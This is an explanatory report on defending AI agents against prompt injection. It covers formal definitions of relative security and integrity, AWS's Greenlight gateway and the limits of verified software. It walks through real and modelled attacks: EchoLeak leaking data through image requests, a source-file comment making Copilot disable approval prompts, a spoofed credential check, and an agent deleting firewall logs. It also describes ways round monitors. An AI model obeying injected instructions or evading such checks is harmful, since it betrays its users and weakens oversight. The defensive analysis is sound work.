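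Relative security also accepts some agents that are clearly unsafe. Suppose a plan lets an outsider guess Alice's four-digit door code once, and replies "right" or "wrong". The reference can distinguish any two codes, because the outsider could guess one of them. An injection that emails the whole code to the attacker therefore distinguishes no additional pairs of codes, so the agent passes, even though the attacker learns in one message what could otherwise take thousands of guesses. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, lets the reference's text b depend on the attacker's text a but not on the secrets. The agent with the door code fails it. Agents covered by the fence theorem pass, because their proof uses the same text for both.

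A monitor that refuses everything also passes, because the attacker never sees anything. Adding a restriction can turn a pass into a failure. Suppose the plan already emails a secret to the attacker, and an injection sends it again by fetching a page. The monitor passes because the injection reveals nothing new. If the monitor then blocks the email but not the fetch, the injection causes a new leak and the monitor fails. The definition measures what injection adds to a plan, so passing is little evidence that the plan was useful or wise.

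The fence theorem also assumes an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages, so it does not cover side channels such as running time. When the theorem's conditions do not hold, even the number of messages can leak information. Suppose the monitor allows fetches only from one newsletter's site. An injection could make the agent request the newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden page if it is 1. Anyone who sees whether the newsletter request arrived learns the bit. The security definition does not cover this leak because it does not compare runs that send different numbers of messages.

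### Actions as well as secrets

An injection can do harm without revealing anything, for instance by moving money. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), a second paper from the same month, adds a definition of relative integrity to cover this. An agent has relative integrity if every sequence of actions an attacker can cause is one the reference could also have produced, given the same trusted inputs and some text from the attacker.

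Suppose Alice asks her agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the email tells the agent to change the payee to Mallory, relative integrity allows the result, because an invoice that named Mallory would have had the same effect. If the email tells the agent to pay Mallory £1,000 as well, relative integrity rules it out, because the reference makes only one payment for this task, whatever the invoice contains. Relative integrity also rules out deleting Bob's email afterwards, because the reference never deletes the email in this task.

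The definition takes the order of events into account. If Alice cancels the payment, an injection that delays the payment until after the cancellation produces a sequence that an agent honouring her request never would. But the definition does not cover harm that the attacker does not influence. An agent with a bug in its plan that makes it pay both Bob and Mallory, regardless of what the invoice contains, still satisfies the definition.

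Models of published attacks show that leaks and unwanted actions can each occur without the other. In an AgentDojo banking attack, a bill makes the agent send the attacker a fixed sum. The extra payment reveals no secret, so the attack fails only relative integrity. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, leaked data through an image request of a kind that the agent makes anyway, so it fails only relative security. In an attack on GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773), a comment in a source file made the agent turn off approval prompts and run a command. The command revealed nothing, but the reference would never have run it.

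An agent can pass both definitions and still be exploitable. For example, a support desk should release the details of an order only to a customer who gives the right credential. The plan passes the customer's email and the true credential to a quarantined model, which checks whether they match. An attacker writes in the email that the check has already succeeded, and the model returns yes. The reference confirms correct guesses, so the attacker learns nothing that they couldn't learn by guessing. The reference also sends the same reply to an honest customer, so the action is not new. But the attacker can use the same email for every customer, while under the reference any given email works for at most one.

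Relative robustness closes this gap by requiring the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. For the support desk, Dongol proves that this property holds exactly when the model never accepts the same email for two different valid credentials. This condition specifies precisely what the model must do, but nobody knows how to prove that a language model meets it. The repaired design doesn't need that proof, because the model only extracts the credential from the email, without seeing the true one, and ordinary code compares the two.

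Records from Tensor Trust, an online game, suggest that the danger is real. Players protect accounts with prompts that tell a model to grant access to anyone who gives a secret code. Players tried one 18-character input, which contained no secret code, against 77 defences that otherwise worked properly, and it got past 43 of them. The accounts held only game money, so Dongol imagined a private record behind each of the 43 and replayed the recorded answers. The input would have obtained all 43 private records.

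The fence theorem extends to both new definitions, under the same conditions as before. The table gives the verdicts on some of the agents from the earlier paper:

| Agent or defence | Relative security (leaks) | Relative integrity (actions) | Relative robustness (both together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injectable tools revoked at the first untrusted read | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| User approves one exact message | Holds | Holds | Holds |
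| Calendar sent in reply to meeting requests | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Fetches allowed only from one address | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Calendar sent only after the email is repeated | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Calendar sent in reply to every email | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Quarantined model without tags | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| User approves a tool, not a message | Fails | Fails | Fails |
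| Spotlighting | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the agents that fail only on actions, an injection causes an action the plan did not call for, such as fetching a permitted page or sending the calendar a second time, without revealing anything new. The harm is mild in these examples, but the same weakness would be expensive if the agents handled payments instead of calendars.

The fixes also have drawbacks. A fence stops the fraudulent bank transfer, but it also blocks the payment the user asked for. Allowing payments only to the user's known billers lets the requested payment through and stops transfers to strangers, though an injection could still make the agent pay a known biller twice. For EchoLeak, the fence removes images from legitimate emails as well as from the malicious one.

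Dongol applies the same definitions to C programs that run partly inside protected hardware, so they are not specific to language models. In both settings, the results are about simplified models of the systems. The model of EchoLeak, for example, leaves out the classifier and the link filter that the real attack evaded.

### From the theorem to the running agent

The fence theorem holds for any language model in the agent, even one the attacker trained, as long as the model acts only through the channels in the definition. The theorem doesn't have to define a good summary or an honest email, because the reference agent serves as the specification. The proof shows that an injection can't make the agent reveal or do anything beyond what the plan would. Everything else the user cares about depends on the plan and on how well the model does its ordinary work.

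The guarantee also depends on the deployed software behaving as the proof assumes. Dongol lists seven assumptions, including that every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, that the attacker cannot see refusals, and that showing the user an answer has no effect the attacker can observe. An application that loads images from an answer violates the last of these, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders cannot count as a trusted source. All seven assumptions concern conventional software, so engineers can test and perhaps prove them.

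Other work also leaves a gap between the proof and the product. *PerMIT* (2026) presents Lean proofs about agents with persistent memory, and notes that the checker certifies the formal statements, not that they match a deployed system. Garby and colleagues narrow this gap by proving theorems about the interpreter that actually calls the model, but they still assume that its developers label data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

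Engineers can also verify the monitor itself. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a monitor written in Lean, with a proof that its decisions match a formal account of its policies. On one benchmark, agents without the monitor made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, while agents with it made none. On another, the monitor lowered the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%.

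## AWS Greenlight and the checking of tool calls by logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a similar commercial monitor, Greenlight, on 1 December 2026 and offers it as a preview. Greenlight turns a company's rules for its AI agents into logic, checks them for mistakes, and refuses any tool call that breaks them. Wheatley (2026) explains in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that most companies have people review an agent's important decisions, and that AWS hopes proofs can replace much of that review.

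AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, claimed of the product that "the mathematical logic proves there is no chance of misinterpretation" (Mzekandaba, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, 2026). Logic can help a great deal once someone has stated a rule formally, but misinterpretation mostly happens before that.

### From a company manual to a refused call

Pogorelec (2026) describes the process in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*. An agent starts with no access to any tool or network address, and the customer decides what to allow. A language model drafts rules from materials the customer chooses, such as procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. A solver then uses logical deduction to look for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Before anyone approves a rule, they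 can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block.

Greenlight sends the approved rules to AgentCore Gateway, a checkpoint between agents and their tools, or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. Both enforce the rules from outside the agent's software, so a prompt injection that takes over the agent cannot rewrite them.

AWS has used this kind of reasoning for more than a decade, for instance to check whether a customer's network settings and access rules leave stored files open to the internet. Those settings and the question about them are already formal, but a company's refund procedure is not.

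### A refund limit in logic

AWS already had a product, AgentCore Policy, that refuses forbidden tool calls. AWS announced it in *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) and made it generally available the following March. AgentCore Policy converts plain-language rules into Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules, and the gateway checks each request against them, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

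Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example of a Cedar rule about refunds. In English, it would be "a refund agent may issue refunds of less than 200". If it is the only rule in force, the gateway allows a call c exactly when

role(c) = refund-agent and tool(c) = process_refund and amount(c) < 200.

(The original also requires the call to come through one particular gateway.) Suppose a customer's message persuades the agent to refund 350. The agent sends a tool call with that amount, but 350 < 200 is false and no rule permits the call, so the gateway refuses it and the refund tool never runs. The persuasiveness of the message doesn't affect the result because the gateway only compares two numbers.

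The rule still has a gap, since it says nothing about repeated refunds. Suppose the company wants the total refunded during one task to stay below 200. To look for a violation, a solver takes the rule together with the opposite of what the company wants, and searches for amounts that satisfy both:

a₁ < 200, a₂ < 200 and a₁ + a₂ ≥ 200.

Two refunds of 150 satisfy all three conditions, so the company learns of the problem before any customer does. It can fix the rule by having the gateway keep a running total T and allow a refund of amount a only if T + a < 200. The total starts at zero, and every permitted refund leaves it below 200, so it stays below 200 however many calls the agent makes.

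Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), sees this kind of analysis as the main advance over AgentCore Policy. Greenlight's solver examines every order in which an agent might call its tools, before the rules take effect. The rules can depend on what has already happened in a task. Greenlight also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as reading customer records and sending email to any address. Those two permissions make up most of Willison's "lethal trifecta", and a program that finds such combinations in a long list of permissions is useful. Somebody must then decide whether the agent can do its job without one of the permissions.

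Like Greenlight, AWS's policy language Dogwood supports rules about sequences of actions. Dogwood is open source, and AgentCore uses it to control these sequences, according to AInauten's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*.

### Which parts have proofs

Cedar has the best-documented proofs in this stack. Its developers modeled its decision procedure in Lean and proved basic facts about the model, such as that it denies a request unless some policy permits it, and that one policy forbidding a request overrides any number that permit it. Customers run a separate engine written in Rust, which the developers test against the Lean model on large numbers of random inputs. This testing is good at finding disagreements between the two, but it doesn't prove the Rust code correct.

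Reports of Greenlight's launch mention no proof of the gateway, Strands Box or the solver, all of which belong to the trusted computing base. They are conventional software, so AWS could verify them, and it has shown interest in doing more verification. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* reports that AWS has given the organisation that develops Lean its largest donation ever, partly in the hope of building verified agents.

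The language model that drafts the rules cannot be verified in the same way. If people approve its drafts without checking them carefully, it becomes part of the trusted computing base too.

### Garman's arithmetic

In announcing Greenlight, Garman argued that small error rates become large ones when an agent works for a long time. An error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops, Garman said, leaves "about a 35% success rate". If each step fails independently and any failure ruins the job, the chance of success is

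0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

The mistake is small and does not affect the argument. With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an error would be about one in 23,000.

It is less clear how much of this problem Greenlight solves. The calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and correct their mistakes. More importantly, a gateway stops only the errors that break a rule. An agent might book a permitted flight on the wrong day, which is a serious error, but the gateway would allow the call. If half of an agent's errors break a rule, and it recovers perfectly whenever the gateway refuses a call, the remaining error rate is 0.05%. The chance of success then rises to 0.9995^1000, or about 61%, which is a large improvement but still leaves about a 39% chance of failure.

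Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Preethi C N, AWS's director of AgentCore, promised "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". Even with every rule enforced, a good share of the agent's jobs could still go wrong.

These percentages are for accidental errors, so they don't apply to an attacker, who chooses which calls to attempt. The gateway refuses a call that breaks a rule however often it is tried, which is an advantage over a model that resists most injections. But suppose one in twenty of an agent's accidental errors is a harmful call that the rules permit. The gateway would stop 95% of the accidental errors but none of the attacks by someone who knows the rules and makes only harmful calls that they permit.

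### English into logic

A solver cannot check whether a formal rule means the same as the English it came from, and the refund rule is easy to mistranslate. If the manual allows refunds "up to 200", the condition should be amount ≤ 200, and the Cedar rule above wrongly rejects a refund of exactly 200. If the manual means 200 per customer, a total that resets with each task is too permissive, because the customer can get further refunds in later tasks. Each version is a well-formed rule in which a solver would find no contradiction.

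*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents, and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated English task descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Such errors are hard to catch because models usually get the grammar of formal languages right, so automatic grammar checks don't flag them.

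Those figures probably overstate the risk for Greenlight. A planning problem is much harder to translate than a spending limit because it describes a whole situation, with its objects, possible actions and goal. Newer models may also do better, since the main search for studies ended in May 2026. Even so, a company with a thousand rules and a translator that is right 99% of the time should expect about ten wrong rules.

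Greenlight helps reviewers somewhat by showing them what a proposed rule would block. This works well for catching rules that are too strict, because somebody will recognise a legitimate refund on the list of blocked calls. A rule that is too loose is harder to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing from the list. Records of normal work may also contain nothing that the rule should have blocked.

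Past records can also mislead the drafting model. According to Mzekandaba, Greenlight infers rules from an agent's earlier behaviour, including "nuances that were never written down". These may include both sensible exceptions that experienced staff would defend and bad habits, and the records do not show which are which.

Dickson makes a similar point about companies' own policies, which are often in binders, in the memories of a few long-serving employees, or in unrecorded exceptions. Mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right. In *Prove It, Part 2*, written for AWS, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) promise "full coverage" from such checks, but that can only mean coverage of the cases that the formal rules describe.

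Some instructions can't be translated well into logic. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, contrasts a cap on refunds, which the finance department can state as a number, with an instruction to use good judgement when a customer is upset. Companies wanted language models in the first place to handle instructions of the second kind.

### What the documentation excludes

Dickson praises AWS for documenting the limits of Greenlight's proofs frankly and listing the assumptions behind each kind of result, down to how numbers are rounded. Some checks end without an answer. Others return "verified, provided that" certain conditions hold, and Dickson advises customers to check each condition themselves.

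One condition is that the tools' reports are accurate. Suppose a rule allows refunds only after an identity check. If the checking tool wrongly returns "verified", the gateway permits the refund, and the proof is still correct because it takes the tool's report as given. This matters most when the tool is a learned component, such as a network that compares a customer's face with a passport photograph, because an attacker who fools the network also satisfies the rule.

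The gateway also cannot identify an administrator unless a rule or the call specifies who is one, and a rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another. A mismatch in a rule that forbids something can let the call through, whereas a mismatch in a rule that permits something is usually just inconvenient, because the gateway refuses by default. This is a good reason to write short lists of what an agent may do instead of long lists of what it may not.

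Actions that avoid the gateway are a bigger gap. Greenlight's permission check covers the gateway and agent environment that the customer names, but according to the documentation, it does not confirm that the agent cannot reach another gateway. A coding agent that can run any program on a developer's machine may have several ways to reach the network. The customer therefore also needs to isolate the agent so that every route out passes through the gateway. The designers of the HACMS quadcopter had to isolate the camera partition in the same way, and Dongol's theorems about monitors assume such isolation.

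Even perfect isolation does not prevent harm that the rules allow. A swindler who lies convincingly about a broken kettle can get a refund of 150, and an email to an approved supplier can contain something the supplier should not see. In June 2026, AWS added a different defence for such cases. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes filters that check the inputs and outputs of tool calls for prompt injections and sensitive data. These filters have to judge the meaning of text, so they cannot be as certain as a comparison between two numbers. They can still stop some attacks that no rule covers, and the limit of 200 remains in place if they fail.

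### Blocked calls and finished tasks

Customers want their agents to finish work as well as obey rules. Dantas and colleagues measure both with the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. An agent whose calls are all refused therefore scores zero, even though it breaks no rules.

Their most striking example comes from a study that used τ-Bench, a test in which agents use tools to carry out transactions. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe action, the agents found another unsafe route. Dantas and colleagues call the loss in completed tasks the verifier tax. CaMeL also completed far fewer banking tasks with its policies switched on, although the policies stopped every attack there.

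Greenlight might do better than the monitors in the survey, whose guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. Greenlight's solver checks every order of calls and may find the other unsafe routes in advance. Closing those routes makes the agent safer but does not show it a safe way to finish the job. A refusal helps most when the agent can understand the reason for it and has a permitted alternative, such as passing a large refund to a manager.

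The evidence for all this is thin. The verifier tax rests on one study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, meaning that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. A more favourable result, in which a monitor reduced unsafe actions by 65%, also comes from a single study, of household agents.

Greenlight has even less evidence behind it, as no independent test appears to have been published. Delta Air Lines plans to use it to check that agents follow the airline's policies, and LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing software, wants its agents to follow the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. Dickson advises companies to first run new rules in a mode that only records what they would have blocked, to name a person responsible for each rule, and to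 keep a human involved in any irreversible action.

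## Whether verified software still favours defenders once it contains AI

AWS built Greenlight to control one company's agents at a time. Some advocates of formal verification claim more broadly that easily produced proofs can give defenders a lasting advantage over attackers. They developed this argument mainly for conventional software, and learned components complicate it.

### The case for a defender's advantage

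The claim's advocates include Galois, a company that develops verification tools, Atlas Computing, a non-profit that promotes them, and Rob McHenry, who was DARPA's acting director in early 2025. Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. Intruders get in by exploiting software that behaves differently from what its developers intended.
2. A proof that the software meets its specification rules out such behaviour, including flaws that nobody has found.
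3. AI makes these proofs cheap enough to cover most of the software that matters.
4. Attackers therefore run out of openings, however capable their own AI becomes.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders will lose if they rely on finding and patching bugs instead of verifying their software. Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this alarming because attackers can search with similar models and need only one bug, while defenders have to find them all.

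Cost used to be the main obstacle to proving software correct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that for most systems the proofs cost more than the bugs they would have prevented. The proof of seL4 took 20 person-years, or about half a day of work for each line of code. (Fisher and colleagues' lower figure of eleven probably leaves out the time spent on general tools.) Kleppmann expects language models to make verification so much cheaper that it becomes mainstream. Some evidence for this predates Claude's proofs about open-source libraries. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that ordinary models tested on more than 12,000 specifications in 2025 produced verified code for 82% of tasks in one proof language but only 27% in another.

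Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* predicts that AI could make verification widespread within years and shift the balance of cyber risk strongly in defenders' favour. According to CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025), McHenry told a security conference that year that combining formal methods with language models could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in the foundations of critical infrastructure. DARPA (2025) claims that its tools can already prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities across nearly all US military systems.

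Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supports part of this argument in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Lohn points out that even a superintelligent AI could not directly break software with a sound proof. It would have to attack the proof's assumptions, such as reliable hardware, which leaves defenders with less to guard.

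The advocates attach conditions. Atlas Computing's forecast depends on better AI tools, more trained specialists and a place for verification in national security strategies. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications. The officials on McHenry's panel named regulation, liability and slow installation as obstacles. One said hospitals take an average of 491 days to install a patch after its release. Verified software must also be installed before it can protect anyone. Galois acknowledges that verification tools are fragmented and warns that AI in hospitals, power grids and military systems adds poorly understood attack surface.

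Intruders can also exploit software that works as its developers wrote it. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) lists four such incidents from a single week. In one, attackers breached the hosting company Vercel through an outside AI tool that had too much access. In another, any user of Lovable, a service for building apps, could read any other user's projects. Runtime Verification, which sells verification, argues that writing a specification forces developers to state whom their system trusts. That would probably have exposed Lovable's flaw, since "no user can read another user's project" is an obvious rule to write down. A tool with too much access is harder to catch, because somebody may have granted that access on purpose.

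### An intrusion that breaks no rule

The main objection to the argument that verified software favours defenders is that systems worth attacking will contain learned components, which an attacker can exploit without violating any proved property. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives an example. A company has an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers, and gives it broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses that tool to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

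If someone had proved that the company's payment system pays only when an authorised account approves, and that it records every approval accurately, both properties would still have held throughout the theft. The proofs would have removed the vulnerabilities in the payment software, but the attacker didn't need to exploit any.

The company could avoid this by using only conventional software, but Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, gives a reason to doubt that companies will. The talk criticises three ways people hope to make AI safe through formal verification, one of which is to verify the models themselves. Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing library, considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large to verify. The image classifiers in the 2026 verification competition were all much smaller.

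Another hope is to prove that an AI system is safe according to a mathematical model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem to showing that the model matches the world. One proposal would require DNA-synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists do not know enough to formally specify that kind of safety, and Hatfield-Dodds suggests they would need something like a thousand years of progress.

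The most relevant criticism here is of proposals to have AI write verified conventional software and use it instead of general-purpose AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes such software but expects machine learning to remain better at some jobs. People will use learned components for those jobs, and someone will have to manage the risks. Making proofs easier to produce does little to change this, because those jobs still lack specifications. Hatfield-Dodds still wants verification included in a wider portfolio of safety work.

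Lohn writes that defenders normally have the advantage of controlling the environment they defend, since they decide which software to run, what connects to what, and who may use it. But when they add AI, they introduce components that attackers can deceive, sometimes in the security tools themselves. They also create new targets. For example, a model trained on many classified reports would be easier to steal than the reports, which are stored in separate places.

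Lohn also warns that AI has historically become harder to secure as it became more capable. In the prompt injection tests of 2026, however, newer models resisted attacks much better than older ones. But companies give more capable models more to do, so each successful attack can cause more harm.

### Keeping agents out of critical systems

The surest way to avoid the problem is to leave agents out of systems where a hijack would be dangerous. Government agencies recommend something close to this for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams, water plants and traffic signals. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety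 decisions for such equipment. Their main reason is that the models are unreliable and make things up, but the agencies also list prompt injection as a risk.

The agencies do not oppose all AI in these systems. Some industrial controllers already run small predictive models, for instance to detect faults. The agencies expect language models to work mainly on business networks, using data copied from the control network. They recommend that the control network push this data out, so that the AI system has no permanent connection into it. Where AI helps control equipment, they want a person involved and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

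Engineers could specify such a one-way connection formally and prove that nothing on the business network can alter the control network. The proof would hold even if an attacker took over the language model, but the attacker could still influence the equipment through its operators. In the agencies' example, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead so staff can schedule maintenance. An attacker who manipulated the predictions might persuade staff to shut down a healthy generator or ignore a failing one. The agencies advise operators to check AI output against other sensors and to keep the skills to run equipment by hand.

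The AI Now Institute, which published Friendly Fire, goes further and advises against using agents at all in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. It does not think human oversight solves the problem, because people working under time pressure tend to approve whatever the agent proposes. The agencies that issued the Australian-led guidance say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

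This is only advice, and organisations are already going against some of it. According to the same Australian-led guidance, agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence. One reason is the speed of attacks. *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up* (Knight, 2026) reports that an attacker recently tripped one of Amazon's detection sensors in 87 seconds. Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said that this used to take hours or more and that defenders have to work much faster.

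If a break-in takes seconds, a defence that waits for someone to read an alert is too slow. However, Amazon's sensors include decoys that imitate ordinary servers, so the 87 seconds may show only how soon an attacker found a decoy, rather than how soon an attack does damage. Amazon also sells automated security services, but its own security staff still approve countermeasures that could be intrusive.

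Governments face the same pressure to let AI act without waiting for a person. In separate guidance on defending networks, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says that AI can significantly improve security, but warns that poorly designed systems create new ways for attackers to get in. It advises organisations to isolate defensive agents and give them more autonomy only as confidence grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Wider verification could relieve some of this pressure. A hospital whose software has fewer exploitable flaws would face fewer fast break-ins, and could more often wait for a person to decide.

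### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Organisations that use agents can try to limit what a hijacker gains. CaMeL and Greenlight take this approach, and OpenAI also recommends it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack that succeeded against ChatGPT in half of the tests with one particular request. Filters usually miss attacks this well developed, so OpenAI also tries to limit the damage. If ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

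The Little Bird's camera partition and CaMeL's test results are good evidence that boundaries can hold. The AI Now Institute accepts that limiting an agent's autonomy can reduce its attack surface, but doubts that this will fully solve the problem.

Those doubts are most justified where an agent's ordinary work is dangerous. Lohn mentions agents that defend a network by stopping programs, wiping computers or temporarily disabling services. An attacker who wants to disrupt a hospital might only have to convince such an agent that the patient records system is infected. The agent would then use its permissions to shut the system down, even if every program in the hospital were free of bugs.

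Engineers could limit the agent to disconnecting, for example, five machines an hour, and prove that the limit holds even if the agent is hijacked. But the agent would then be unable to contain a real attack that spread to fifty machines in a few minutes. A higher limit would help it contain fast attacks but would also let a hijacker disconnect more machines, and the hospital could not use a proof to determine which danger is greater.

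People also tend to set boundaries too loosely. In another example from the Australian-led guidance, a company gives an agent that installs software updates write access to files across its computers. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The agent did not need write access to the logs to install patches, so the company could have withheld it with almost no downside. A solver like Greenlight's might have found the excess permission in advance.

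### Agents compared with human staff

OpenAI also compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Companies know that some customers will lie to these workers, so they limit refunds and flag suspicious messages. On this view, a company can use an agent even if attackers sometimes deceive it, just as it employs people who can be deceived. OpenAI expects the most intelligent models to resist manipulation better than people do, though using one may not always be practical or affordable.

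Proofs about software never protected a company from a clerk who believed a fraudulent email. Replacing that clerk with an AI agent keeps an existing weakness in place, but the agent adds a new one if it replaces a conventional program or gains access that no clerk had.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. Scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models work. That difference matters little by itself, because a company loses the same money either way. How easily attackers can find a deception that works and how widely they can use it matter more.

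Lohn's study gives reasons to think that agents are worse than people in both respects. An attacker can test a manipulation billions of times on the target AI system, or a similar one, before the real attack, but can't practise on a copy of a particular person. If a few AI systems defend many organisations, a weakness in one system could expose all of those organisations at once. Friendly Fire is a small example of this. Lohn notes, however, that organisations already share operating systems, cloud services and antivirus products, and that developers could instruct AI systems to vary their methods.

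Replacing staff with agents may also make recovery harder. Although people are often the weakest part of a system's security, an attacker cannot control them through a network, and they can take over when a computer fails. If designers remove the steering wheel from an autonomous vehicle or the console from an industrial control system, nobody can take over after an attack. Even if the controls remain, people may forget how to use them.

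According to the Australian-led guidance, rules designed for people do not always suit AI agents. Companies often look for insider threats by watching for unusual behaviour, but a hijacked agent can steal data through its legitimate access while appearing to work normally.

### The routes that proofs close

Proofs could close most of the other ways into a system, even if attackers can still deceive its AI agents. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, an interview with Kathleen Fisher, who co-wrote the account of HACMS, and Byron Cook of AWS, raises the prospect of rewriting much of society's software and reducing cyber risk for the long term. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, memory errors such as buffer overflows account for 70% of all security vulnerabilities, and proofs can rule them out.

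Such proofs also limit what an attacker can do after hijacking an agent. If they removed the flaws in the sandbox or browser around the agent, the attacker would have only the agent's own permissions.

However, removing 70% of vulnerabilities would not necessarily prevent 70% of break-ins, because attackers can choose among the flaws that remain. Suppose a company's software has 100 exploitable flaws, 70 of them memory errors. Removing those 70 lengthens an attacker's search but leaves 30 ways in. Now suppose that proofs remove all 100, and the company gives an AI assistant access to its mailbox. An attacker may then only need to send a persuasive email. The company is still safer than before if the assistant's permissions are narrow, because the attacker can misuse the assistant but cannot take over the server.

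This benefit also depends on people verifying the software and using it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes missing tools, high costs and slow adoption as practical barriers. Banks and governments still rely on programs in COBOL, an old language with many incompatible versions, and researchers who tried to define it formally in the 1990s covered only about 40% of it. Programs that do several things at once are also hard to verify, and the multicore version of seL4 has no proof.

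The estimate of costs starts from limited evidence that the work of proving grows with the square of a program's length. If seL4's 10,000 lines took 20 person-years, a program of n lines would take

20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years.

This gives about 4,400 person-years for libcurl, a 149,000-line library that billions of devices use to transfer data, and 320 million person-years for Linux, which has 40 million lines. According to the essay, AI will most plausibly speed up the work three- to tenfold over the next few years, and most projects should stay well below 500,000 lines.

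That forecast already looks too cautious. Claude wrote its 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks, which would have taken 18,000 person-years at seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year. Machine-written proofs are probably much longer, and "does not crash" is a far weaker specification than seL4's, so this comparison overstates the speed-up, but it is still likely to be well over tenfold.

AI helps less with adoption. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections, but few people use it. Developers would have to rewrite their applications to switch to it from the popular OpenSSL. Claude's proofs avoid this problem because they cover libraries that people already use. But somebody has to update the proofs whenever a library changes, and the volunteers who maintain free software would do much of that work while everyone benefited.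 Organisations that run critical infrastructure are often reluctant to install even urgent security patches.

### Which defenders gain

Lohn does not think there is a single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Lohn collects nine arguments that cyberspace favours defence, nine that it favours offence, and 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict, and considers how AI might affect each. The question is difficult partly because "offence-defence balance" can refer to how tempting an attack is, how much each side has to spend, or how much damage attacks do.

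Verified software that contains AI agents might reduce the worst damage an attack can do, because it would have fewer flaws that let an attacker take over a whole system. But more people might be able to attack it, since writing an email that deceives an agent takes less technical skill than breaking into a browser.

CSET's summary of the work concludes that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers, but calls this advantage "far from guaranteed". CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, finds that AI has historically helped defenders but could favour attackers as it becomes more autonomous. Both appeared before the large proof projects of 2026, which strengthen the case that defenders have the advantage in conventional software.

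The results will probably also differ between defenders. Large companies already employ skilled security teams, so Lohn expects AI to help smaller organisations more, including many that run critical infrastructure. A small water company could benefit from verified libraries without hiring a specialist, because the libraries could arrive in ordinary software updates. But it cannot pay people to watch its network day and night, so it has more reason than a large bank to give that job to an AI agent.
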